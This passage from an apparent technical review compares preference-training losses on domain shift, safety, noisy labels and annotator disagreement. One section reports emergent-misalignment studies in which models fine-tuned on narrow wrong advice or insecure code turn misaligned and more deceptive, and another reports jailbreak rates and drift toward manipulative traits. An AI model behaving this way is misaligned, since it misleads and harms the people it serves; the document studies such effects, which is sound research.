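| News summaries | target | 56.8% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 60.4% | 58.7% | 43.7% |
| Cooking answers | none | 62.0% | 61.5% | 51.3% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Cooking answers | source | 61.5% | 59.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 58.6% | 48.1% |
| Cooking answers | both domains | 58.8% | 66.3% | 59.7% | 57.4% | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Cooking answers | target | 64.7% | 58.3% | 54.9% | 58.2% | 54.7% | 60.1% |

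Llama and OLMo rank the three losses differently in all eight rows of the table. Random rankings would differ in all eight about 23% of the time, so the table gives no evidence of a stable ranking across models. Rankings are only slightly more consistent across tasks. The news and cooking rankings match in two of eight cases: Llama with source SFT and OLMo with SFT on both domains.

Some of the variation probably comes from runs that failed to learn much. DPO on Reddit preferences raised OLMo's Reddit score from 41.5% to 87.8% when SFT had used both domains, but lowered it from 43.1% to 40.7% when SFT had used Reddit alone. The loss and preference pairs were the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain. A change in format may be responsible, since models could write up to 1,024 tokens and a judge looking for concise summaries would penalise a model that had not learned when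 to stop.

The training settings are also uncertain. In January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues gave a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all three offline losses. In a revised version, they give 10⁻⁵ for DPO and ORPO and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO, about a twelfth as high. The win rates for summaries and advice are identical in the two versions, so at least one set of reported learning rates must be wrong. If the revised set is right, KTO's smaller gains on Llama may come from its lower learning rate. The researchers also fixed the random seeds and report no error bars.

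The scores come from the final checkpoint of each run, which can put a loss at a disadvantage if the model's quality peaks early in training, as it did with DPO on HH-RLHF in *Ultra-DPO* (2026). A low win rate can therefore result from too much training as well as too little.

### Engineering answers to cooking questions

The gaps were small on cooking questions, but Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the judge was missing something. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one Llama model trained with DPO on engineering answers wrote mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. The judge often rated such answers as helpful.

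The model seems to apply one community's standards to another, which is close to the kind of carry-over that matters for values. To measure this, the researchers told a second judge to reward answers written in a culinary style and penalise technical jargon. Models trained only on engineering data lost 3.0 points with SFT and 3.8 with DPO. A DPO model trained on synthetic cooking answers gained 3.5.

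But the model fine-tuned only on real cooking answers, without any engineering data, lost 3.5 points too. The second judge may simply have given lower scores to Reddit's informal style. The turkey answer shows that such carry-over can happen, but the scores don't show how common it is. This judge scored only SFT and DPO, so we can't tell from its scores whether KTO or ORPO carries over less.

### Safety on unfamiliar requests

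The safety experiment scored models by the share of their responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. The base OLMo model scored 48.2% on requests involving violence. After preference training on cybercrime pairs, with no SFT, it scored 76.5% with KTO, 58.1% with DPO and 42.7% with ORPO. When SFT on both domains came first, DPO and KTO scored nearly the same, at 65.7% and 65.0%, and ORPO scored 39.6%.

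ORPO raised OLMo's safety on cybercrime from 35.9% to 47.0% but lowered it on violence, while DPO and KTO improved both. The losses seem to differ in the direction of their effects, possibly because ORPO trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, which were only the safer of two. Plain SFT on the source data gave target scores of 39% to 42%, close to ORPO's.

Only DPO sharply lowered OLMo's score on violence. OLMo reached 95.6% after SFT on safe responses from a larger model, but fell to 63.1% when DPO then trained it to prefer those responses to the originals. It stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO, as Llama did with all three losses. Likelihood displacement could explain the fall, and ORPO's imitation term would counteract that displacement. KTO could have avoided the fall because of its much lower learning rate in the revised settings, regardless of its formula.

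A moderation score can't distinguish a considered refusal from an off-topic or garbled reply, because the tool flags neither. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used a design that rules out some of these interpretations. They gave LLaMA-7B, a much older model, one round of SFT on ordinary instructions, then trained separate models from it with DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO on a mix of instruction and safety preferences. They kept only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

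A larger Llama model judged the responses, and on safety it agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time. The table shows how often each model gave inappropriate or hazardous information in reply to harmful requests, at a sampling temperature of 1. The first column uses held-out requests from the training source, and the others use two unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
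|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |

The models did not get these results by refusing everything. DPO wrongly refused at most 2.2% of the harmless prompts in any test set, and KTO and ORPO refused even fewer. But those prompts were ordinary instructions, so they would not reveal whether a model refuses whenever a question mentions a weapon or a drug. Such a model would do well on all the harmful sets, so the design cannot distinguish it from a safe one.

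Janiak and colleagues say that ORPO generalises worst and attribute this to its supervised term. A simpler account is that the three offline losses changed the model in the same way but by different amounts. The table below shows each fall in harmful answers as a change in log-odds from the SFT model.

| Training | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2.8 | −2.4 | −6.1 |
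| KTO | −1.8 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| ORPO | −1.0 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| PPO | −1.5 | −1.9 | −6.2 |

KTO changed the model between half and two thirds as much as DPO did on every dataset, and ORPO changed it about 30% to 40% as much. Losses that differ only in strength would produce roughly this pattern. KTO's settings fit this explanation, because it ran with β = 0.5 while DPO ran with β = 0.1, which gave KTO a stronger pull towards the reference policy. ORPO's smaller change is harder to explain by small training steps, because its learning rate was eight times DPO's. PPO does not fit the pattern, since it changed the model less than KTO on familiar requests but about twice as much on DataAdvisor.

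Models with equal refusal rates could still behave differently. Janiak and colleagues also checked whether a refusal offered a constructive alternative, compared with a reference answer. The success rate fell by 19 points for DPO, 54 for ORPO and 63 for KTO between familiar requests and DataAdvisor. They link DPO's advantage to its tendency towards long answers, which made it less concise on harmless prompts. So a model may appear more considerate in a new domain because it has learned to write more.

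### Training data from the new domain

Karouzos and colleagues got their largest improvements by changing the training data. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answer prompts from the target domain, then built preference pairs with its answers as chosen and the original human text as rejected. They call this pseudo-labelling because no person compares the two. They then used this synthetic data for both SFT and preference training.

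On news summaries, the Llama model scored 83.4% after SFT alone, 83.0% after KTO, 82.4% after ORPO and 78.5% after DPO. The best result without synthetic data was 68.5%. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it.

SFT alone did best, so the preference losses added nothing here. The gain came from the larger model's writing, and the researchers tested how much of it depended on the summaries being about news. When the larger model summarised Reddit posts instead, SFT on its summaries gave a news score of 44.2%, compared with 36.1% for the original Reddit summaries and 83.4% for synthetic news summaries. Better writing therefore raised the score by 8 points, and using the right domain raised it by another 39. With DPO, the gains were 5 and 16 points.

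This supports the view that data matter more than the loss, although after SFT on Reddit data, models trained with the three offline losses still differed by 23 points on news for Llama and 14 for OLMo. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also finds that data matter, as its smaller, curated mixture beats larger datasets on a range of benchmarks. But it uses DPO throughout, so it can't show whether data matter more than the loss.

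### The cost in variety

The synthetic data made the model's summaries much more alike. For each of 500 news articles, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries from each Llama model and measured semantic diversity, which is one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of summaries of the same article.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
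| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on both domains, Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Models trained on synthetic data also reused one template for summaries of unrelated articles, opening with "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argues or recommends. About 10% of their summaries followed it, the same rate as in the larger model's own writing, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. These models still had the highest win rates with the judge. The preference losses can't have caused the low diversity, because SFT alone reduced diversity just as much.

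With Reddit data, the losses differed in more than degree. KTO raised Llama's news score by 15 points and lowered diversity by 0.05, while ORPO left the score almost unchanged and lowered diversity by 0.14. If the losses differed only in how far they moved the model along one path, ORPO should not have had both the smaller gain and the larger drop in diversity. ORPO's imitation term is a likely cause, since it continues SFT on the chosen summaries and so can narrow the model's style without improving it. This comparison uses only one model and one run per loss.

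Janiak and colleagues found the reverse for ORPO. On a similar measure, ORPO did not reduce diversity relative to SFT, while DPO, KTO and PPO did. When they averaged three measures, the methods scored about the same. Neither study measured the diversity of opinions. Sixteen answers can express the same stance in very different words, and a model whose phrasing becomes less varied may still be as likely as before to take either side.

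### Narrow training data with broad effects

The largest known changes under distribution shift come from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

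The effect depends on the starting model and on details of the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it by training GPT-4o on insecure code, which raised the model's misalignment score on a deception test by 23 percentage points. Among open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, those that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of prompts but kept their content, for example by turning requests for medical advice into coding tasks. It found that format alone could change the effect substantially.

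These experiments used imitation, not preference pairs. No study appears to have trained models on harmful narrow pairs with several offline losses and compared how far the behaviour spread. Bhalla and colleagues' experiments on instilling a character trait, which used DPO, did not compare losses either. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) suggests that rejected answers may matter. Fine-tuning with SFT alone did not steer models away from misalignment, but adding a DPO term with misaligned responses as the rejected answers did.

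The closest comparison of losses uses harmless training data. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity with six methods, including SFT, DPO and ORPO, then asked whether the models agreed with statements expressing narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, agreement had clearly risen with SFT and DPO, but there was no statistically significant change with ORPO at any stage.

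ORPO's result is surprising because its loss contains the SFT loss. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO stabilises the model by contrasting safe and unsafe answers. But DPO also used unsafe rejected answers, so that contrast alone can't explain why only DPO drifted. SFT used none, so the methods weren't trained on quite the same data. The printed formulas also differ from the usual ones. The DPO loss has no reference policy, and the ORPO loss compares plain log-probabilities instead of odds.

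The models trained with ORPO may simply have learned less. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the Llama model trained with ORPO solved 60.0% of the GSM8K problems, while one trained with a variant of SFT solved 73.5%. The ORPO model also had the lowest jailbreak success rate at that stage, 8.7%, but the rate for the SFT variant was only 9.3%, even though that model had learned much more mathematics. The variant uses training prompts that instruct the model to show an unwanted behaviour, so that it won't do so unprompted, but it still produced a clear rise in the personality scores. Comparing ORPO and DPO models of equal mathematical ability would show whether ORPO protects a model's character or only trains it more slowly.

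## Wrong labels in the training data

None of the six losses has a term for wrong labels, yet writers often rank them by how well they cope with such errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends KTO for noisy labels and says IPO is more robust than DPO because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. The formulas support the advice about KTO, with qualifications, but contradict the reason given for IPO. The kind of error matters more than the loss, because random errors weaken a learned preference, while errors concentrated on one kind of answer can reverse it under every loss.

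### Slips, biases and honest disagreement

A random flip is a mistake, such as a misclick, that is equally likely on every pair. A content-dependent flip is more likely on some pairs than on others. Annotators may, for instance, lose concentration on long answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of annotators favouring GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. A label that contradicts the majority reflects disagreement rather than error if the annotator sincerely prefers the other answer.

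With one label per pair, nobody can reliably tell a wrong label from a label given by someone who holds the minority view. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu prove this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) for a method that already knows what share of annotators prefer each answer. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the method misjudges whether it was flipped at least 40% of the time on a question that splits people 60 to 40, and at least 1% of the time on one that splits them 99 to 1. To find every flip among 20,000 pairs, it would need majorities of roughly 19,999 in 20,000.

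This limit also affects estimates of how common errors are. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier estimates of 20% to 40% noise in preference data. Any such estimate based on disagreement between raters counts sincere minority votes as mistakes.

### How hard each loss pulls on a wrong label

Suppose one pair records the wrong answer as chosen, and let h be the model's margin in favour of that answer. As the model learns the true preference from other pairs, h turns negative. The label's pull, −dL/dh, where L is the loss, measures how strongly the pair pushes the model back towards the error. The last three columns give the pull at β = 0.1 as a multiple of its value at h = 0.

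| Loss | Pull towards the recorded label | h = −5 | h = −20 | h = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βh) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| IPO | 1/β − 2h | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| SLiC hinge | β, as long as h is below 1/β | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KTO | λ_D·βσ(u)σ(−u), with u = β(s − z₀) | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The KTO row shows the slope with respect to s, the score of an answer labelled desirable. Its numbers apply when the weights are equal, the baseline is zero and the margin is split evenly between the two answers.

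DPO's pull rises to a ceiling of β, twice its starting value. Liang and colleagues object that DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model's preference contradicts the label, which are the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. But those labels may equally be correct ones that the model has yet to learn, and DPO weights both kinds of pair by the same formula.

Under IPO, a mislabelled pair's pull on the model grows without limit as its margin moves away from the target. The fixed target, 5 at β = 0.1, limits only the margin the model reaches if it memorises the wrong label. The unlimited growth may seldom matter in practice. If correctly labelled copies of the pair have reached their target of 5, the wrong copy has a margin of −5, and its pull is only twice what it was at a margin of 0. IPO becomes more sensitive than DPO to wrong labels when margins far overshoot the target.

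KTO's gradient becomes small when the model strongly contradicts a label. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it can also keep KTO from recovering a good answer.

SimPO's pull is βσ(γ − βm), where m is the gap in average log-probability. It has the same ceiling as DPO's but can begin near that ceiling if the starting model gives the better answer a much higher average log-probability. ORPO's imitation term pulls on the chosen answer's average log-probability with a constant strength of 1, so a wrong label keeps training the model to imitate the worse answer, no matter how low that answer's probability falls.

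### What random flips do to the targets

If a share p of annotators prefer an answer and each label flips with probability ε, the answer wins a share

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

of the recorded labels. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the share falls to 0.74. Putting this into the formulas for the best margin on two answers gives the following targets.

| Target at β = 0.1 | Correct labels | 20% flipped |
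|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for the first answer | 90% | 74% |
| DPO log-odds, βh | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| DPO margin, h | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| IPO margin, h | 4 | 2.4 |
| Hinge margin, h | 10 | 10 |

No loss reverses the preference if fewer than half the labels are flipped at random. The recorded share differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), where p is the true share and ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so the majority stays the same. IPO's margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε on every prompt. With 20% of labels flipped, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.06 would restore it. DPO's margin shrinks more where annotators agree more. At the same flip rate and β = 0.1, a 60% majority keeps 59% of its margin and a 90% majority keeps 48%. A unanimous preference, whose target would otherwise be infinite, gets a target of 13.9.

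Even so, a weaker preference can change what the model writes. In the expenses example, the margin must exceed 6 before the model recommends reporting the colleague more often than a private word. If 70% of annotators favour reporting, DPO's ideal margin at β = 0.1 is 8.5, and the ideal policy recommends reporting. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the margin falls to 4.9, and the ideal policy recommends a private word three times as often as reporting.

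KTO's ideal ranking, like the hinge's, does not depend on the flip rate. With equal weights and a fixed baseline, the losses for an example and for the same example with the opposite label add up to a constant. Random flips at rate ε therefore scale the trainable part of the loss by 1 − 2ε and leave its minimum in place. Nishimori and colleagues call losses with this property symmetric and show that, under their noise model, these losses rank reward functions the same way with and without flips. The drawback is that a symmetric loss, like the hinge, tolerates errors by ignoring the size of the minority, even when the minority labels reflect real preferences.

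### When errors depend on the content

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, but these annotators mark the long one 40% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The other annotators prefer the long answer and always mark it. Then 24% of the labels are wrong, and 36% favor the short answer. All three losses now train the model to prefer the long answer. DPO's target log-odds become −0.58, and at β = 0.1, IPO's margin becomes −1.4 and the hinge's becomes −10.

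Nishimori et al. and Liang et al. both argue that one-sided errors are equivalent to random flips, because swapping the order of two answers also swaps the label. This is true of a bias towards whichever answer appears first, provided the order is random, but not of a bias towards a recognisable kind of answer. Random flips at the average rate of 24% would have left the short answer with 55% of the labels, instead of the 36% it received. The guarantee for symmetric losses therefore does not protect against an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers.

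Such errors can also affect how the model treats correctly labelled pairs, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. If the errors favour long answers to history questions, the model may learn to prefer long answers to cooking questions too.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Two variants of DPO include an estimate of the error rate, ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing, which means treating every label as only probably right:

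L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

The loss on a single label is lowest when σ(βh) = 1 − ε, so cDPO stops the margin from growing indefinitely. But it doesn't correct the average for flipped labels. When 74% of the labels favor the first answer and ε = 0.2, cDPO behaves as if the labels had been flipped a second time. This lowers its target share to 0.64 and its target log-odds to 0.59, which is further from the correct 2.20 than ordinary DPO's 1.05.

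Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong labels. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), which studies noise that depends on content, gives the formula as

L_rDPO = [−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε).

rDPO turns a recorded share q into (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For q = 0.74 and ε = 0.2, the result is 0.90, which is the true share, so rDPO recovers DPO's original target on average.

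The correction depends on knowing the error rate. If the true rate is 20% but the developer enters 10%, rDPO's target share is 0.80. If the developer enters 25%, the target is 0.98. At 30% the formula gives an impossible share of 1.1, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. The loss also falls without limit at any positive ε if the network memorises individual labels, since the debiasing works only on averages. Neither variant can correct errors that depend on content, because both apply a single rate to every pair.

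cDPO's formula also serves a different purpose. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces 1 − ε with the estimated share of people who prefer the first answer, so the remainder stands for real variation between people. The arithmetic is identical whether a 30% remainder consists of errors or of a minority's sincere views. The developer has to decide which it is, and no loss can do so from the labels.

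### Experiments with random flips

Liang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets, then trained two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers. The table, calculated from their results, shows the fall in win rate in percentage points across the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | Average fall, 20% flipped | Largest fall, 20% flipped | Average fall, 40% flipped | Largest fall, 40% flipped |
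|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 21.6 |
| IPO | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| rDPO | 2.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| cDPO | 4.0 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 17.4 |
| ROPO | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The often-quoted falls of 14.4 points for DPO and 5.0 for IPO are their worst cases. On average IPO fell less than DPO, but at 40% it fell more in three of the six combinations. These results are too mixed to establish that IPO is the more robust loss.

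ROPO adds a term to DPO that reduces the influence of labels that strongly conflict with the model's preferences to about a quarter of its peak. It also discards the pairs with the highest losses and replaces some of them using new answers sampled from the model. On Reddit summaries with no labels deliberately flipped, ROPO beat DPO by 16 points with Mistral. Liang and colleagues take such leads as evidence of errors already in the data, but the leads could also come from the new answers, which weren't used in training with the other losses. In a test on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the added term alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding new answers brought no further gain.

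Longer training on noisy data made DPO worse. With 20% of the Reddit labels flipped, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass over the data to 48.6% after three. A model that memorises individual labels would decline in this way, because it fits the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

Luo and colleagues compared the two corrections more cleanly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds and gave cDPO and rDPO the true error rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels.

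| Loss | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

The order matches the calculation above, in which cDPO weakens the preference a second time and rDPO restores it. But rDPO recovered only part of the loss, even though it used an error rate that a developer would not normally know.

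*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how wrong labels affect SimPO. It also introduces γ-PO, which gives each pair its own target margin, larger when the model already separates the two answers clearly. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, flipping 20% of labels lowered the average benchmark score from 26.9 to 23.1 for ordinary SimPO and from 29.0 to 24.7 for the γ-PO version. The γ-PO version had the highest score with and without the flipped labels, but it lost slightly more than SimPO, so its lead is not evidence that it resists errors better.

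### Why the rankings conflict

γ-PO fares much worse in Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its win rate fell from 51.9% to 31.3% as the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%, while the authors' own method stayed above 61%. The test used the Vicuna question set, which has only 80 prompts, so sampling error is about 11 points either way for each figure. The fall of 20 points is probably real, but many of the smaller gaps between methods may not be.

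Papers also differ in which method they call rDPO. The formula that Sun and colleagues print for rDPO is cDPO's, so their rDPO results may be for label smoothing. Cho and colleagues credit their rDPO baseline to a paper whose method Sun and colleagues list separately as R-DPO. On data without added flips, nobody knows the right value of ε, and label smoothing can outperform rDPO. On one AlpacaEval 2 measure with Llama-3-8B, *RE-PO* (2025) reports scores of 41.3 for DPO with label smoothing, 37.3 for rDPO, and 44.1 for its own method, which estimates how likely each label is to be right. Cho and colleagues found that RE-PO's method did no better than plain DPO on average.

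In each of these studies, the authors' own method performed best. Authors have more reason to tune their own method than competing methods, and they choose the type of noise, the opponent and the benchmark. A ranking that appears in only one group's paper is therefore weak evidence, though it may still be correct.

The methods may also beat DPO for reasons unrelated to finding wrong labels. PLC-DPO uses the model's own margin to mix three losses for each pair: one that uses the label as given, one that reverses it and one that treats the pair as a tie. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO relies fully on most labels and less on those that conflict with the model's preferences. With 20% of labels flipped, they found that 43% of RW-DPO's correction fell on the wrong labels, compared with 20% for PLC-DPO, which is no better than chance. Yet over all flip rates the two methods had almost the same win rate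 against DPO trained on the original labels, 54.1% and 54.0%, and both beat it even when no labels had been flipped. Gentler training on all pairs could account for much of the gain.

None of the studies with added flips described here tested KTO, so the advice to use it for noisy labels rests on its formula.

### Weakened and reversed preferences

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *When Human Preferences Flip* that content-dependent errors did more than weaken preferences. They built a model that scored each pair on features such as answer length and how predictable the text was, then flipped the labels of every pair above a threshold, so the errors fell on particular kinds of pairs. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart.

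Xu and colleagues describe DPO and SimPO as the losses most sensitive to wrong labels. On HH_Golden with 10% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell from 87.0% to 34.1% and SimPO's from 65.1% to 30.0%, while rDPO's rose from 77.3% to 82.8%. The pattern does not hold for every model. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, SimPO had the lowest win rate of the methods tested with Llama-3.1-8B, at 39.0%, but with Mistral-7B SimPO's win rate was 45.0%, well above DPO's 35.4% and rDPO's 36.7%.

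Ranking accuracy better indicates what the models learned. If the DPO model had learned no clear preference on the affected kinds of pairs, it would have ranked them at chance and stayed accurate elsewhere. If it had learned the errors, it would have ranked those pairs in the wrong order. The table compares the accuracy expected in each case with the accuracy Xu and colleagues measured on correctly labelled HH_Golden test pairs, assuming that the affected kinds are as common there as in training.

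| Labels flipped | DPO's measured accuracy | Expected if it guesses | Expected if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 89.1% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 84.2% | 69.6% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 79.3% | 59.8% |

At 10% the result looks like guessing, but by 40% it matches full reversal. The other losses followed almost the same pattern. At 40%, SimPO, ROPO, cDPO and rDPO scored between 56.8% and 62.0%, so the choice among them made little difference. Xu and colleagues' own method, FA-DPO, kept 98.8% accuracy by estimating a separate flip probability for each pair. That estimate used the answers' length, which was one of the features behind the artificial errors. Real annotators' biases may be harder to guess.

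A judge's comparisons may not reveal that a model no longer ranks responses as the annotators did. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, the Pythia model trained with DPO ranked 51.9% of test pairs correctly, which is close to chance. It still beat the SFT model in 64.4% of comparisons, against 67.0% with the original labels. On HH_Golden, by contrast, the win rate collapsed while 93.5% of rankings were still correct.

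Luo and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to artificial comparisons and measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one, which separates the preference's direction from its strength. When labels were flipped at random, rDPO cut DPO's overall error by about a third but left the angle at 0.38 radians, or 22 degrees. Its correction for the error rate restored the strength of the preference without improving its direction. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was 0.59 radians for both losses, compared with 0.15 with correct labels.

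These results suggest that random errors mostly make a model worse at what the annotators wanted, while biased errors can give it different preferences. It is less certain that those preferences would include moral or political stances, because the experiments measured rankings and win rates, not opinions. In the closest evidence, Bhatia and colleagues' pairs with opposed stances, DPO moved the Llama model strongly towards whichever stance the labels favoured. Swapping every label in those pairs amounts to the most extreme content-dependent error. A milder bias, such as annotators rejecting well-argued answers for a position they dislike, would move the model in the same direction, but less strongly.

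## Disagreement among annotators

Annotators with different values may label the same pair in opposite ways. When their labels are pooled for training, DPO and IPO both rank answers by their average chance of winning a comparison, and differ only in how far apart they push the answers. The hinge loss can produce a different ranking when a prompt has three or more answers. These results assume ideal training, and nobody appears to have compared the losses on models trained with real, recorded disagreement.

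### Losses as voting rules

A trained model has one distribution over answers to each prompt, whoever is asking. The loss doesn't take into account which annotator gave each label. With enough labels, its minimum depends only on the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each other answer, how often each pair appears, and usually the reference policy. Training to that minimum turns the annotators' votes into a probability for each answer. Voting theorists call this a probabilistic voting rule. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) study DPO in these terms in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. They deliberately ignore how training on one pair changes the probability of similar texts, so that any odd behaviour they find must come from the aggregation itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) claims more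 generally that every preference-learning objective defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designer intended one.

No rule for combining annotators' rankings can have every property one might want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If a method always respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it always reproduces the same person's ranking.

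Respect for unanimity is the easier condition to meet. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that a broad class of convex losses meets it when rewards are linear in an answer's features and the comparisons cover all directions evenly. The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and monotonic, so it covers DPO's logistic loss but not the hinge loss, which has a kink, or IPO's loss, which is a parabola. The losses below fail the other condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

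### The normalized Borda count

Suppose the answers in the dataset come from a distribution μ, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the share of annotators who prefer y to y′. The normalized Borda count of an answer y is

NBC(y) = Σ μ(y′) · p(y ≻ y′),

with the sum running over all the answers y′ and p(y ≻ y) set to one half. It is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from the Borda count, an old voting method that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it.

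Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by this count when all pairs are equally common. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to DPO and to unequal sampling. The reason is short. At the lowest point of the DPO loss, the slope with respect to each answer's implicit reward r(y) is zero, which means that

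Σ μ(y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = NBC(y).

The left side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher count must have a higher implicit reward. The argument assumes ideal training, but it doesn't require the annotators' preferences to fit the Bradley–Terry model.

IPO reaches the same ranking more directly, because its objective uses the normalized Borda count as the reward. Its ideal margin between two answers is [NBC(y) − NBC(y′)]/β. With the same data, ideal DPO and ideal IPO therefore put the implicit rewards in the same order, but the gaps between them differ in size. As in the two-answer case, the reference policy can still make a low-ranked answer the most probable.

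Two losses can rank answers the same way and still be different voting rules. Holliday and colleagues show that IPO, trained offline on complete rankings, implements a version of "proportional Borda", a lottery that favours answers with more Borda points, adjusted by the reference policy. This lottery satisfies two conditions that DPO can violate. Roughly, adding an annotator who ranks an answer first should not make that answer less likely, and adding one who ranks it last should not make it more likely.

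### A compromise that few people want

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the Borda ranking differs from the ranking by average reward. Three groups of equal size judge summaries, and each group's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
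| Normalized Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest count, so DPO ranks it first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". It happens because a comparison gives at most one vote, however strong the preference. Group 2 strongly prefers the short summary to the medium one, but this takes at most one vote per comparison from the medium summary, while group 3's mild preference for the medium summary adds nearly three quarters of a vote.

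The reversal is real, but DPO's resulting preference for medium summaries is very weak. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy writes a medium summary 1.14 times as often as a short one, and IPO's does so 1.03 times as often. A policy that maximised average reward under the same penalty would write a short summary 28 times as often as a medium one. The example therefore shows DPO failing to reflect strong preferences more than it shows DPO strongly favouring a compromise. This changes if β is very small. At β = 0.003, DPO's ideal policy would write a medium summary about 70 times as often as a short one.

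### Three answers with two possible winners

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example where the losses favor different answers. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats each of B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%.

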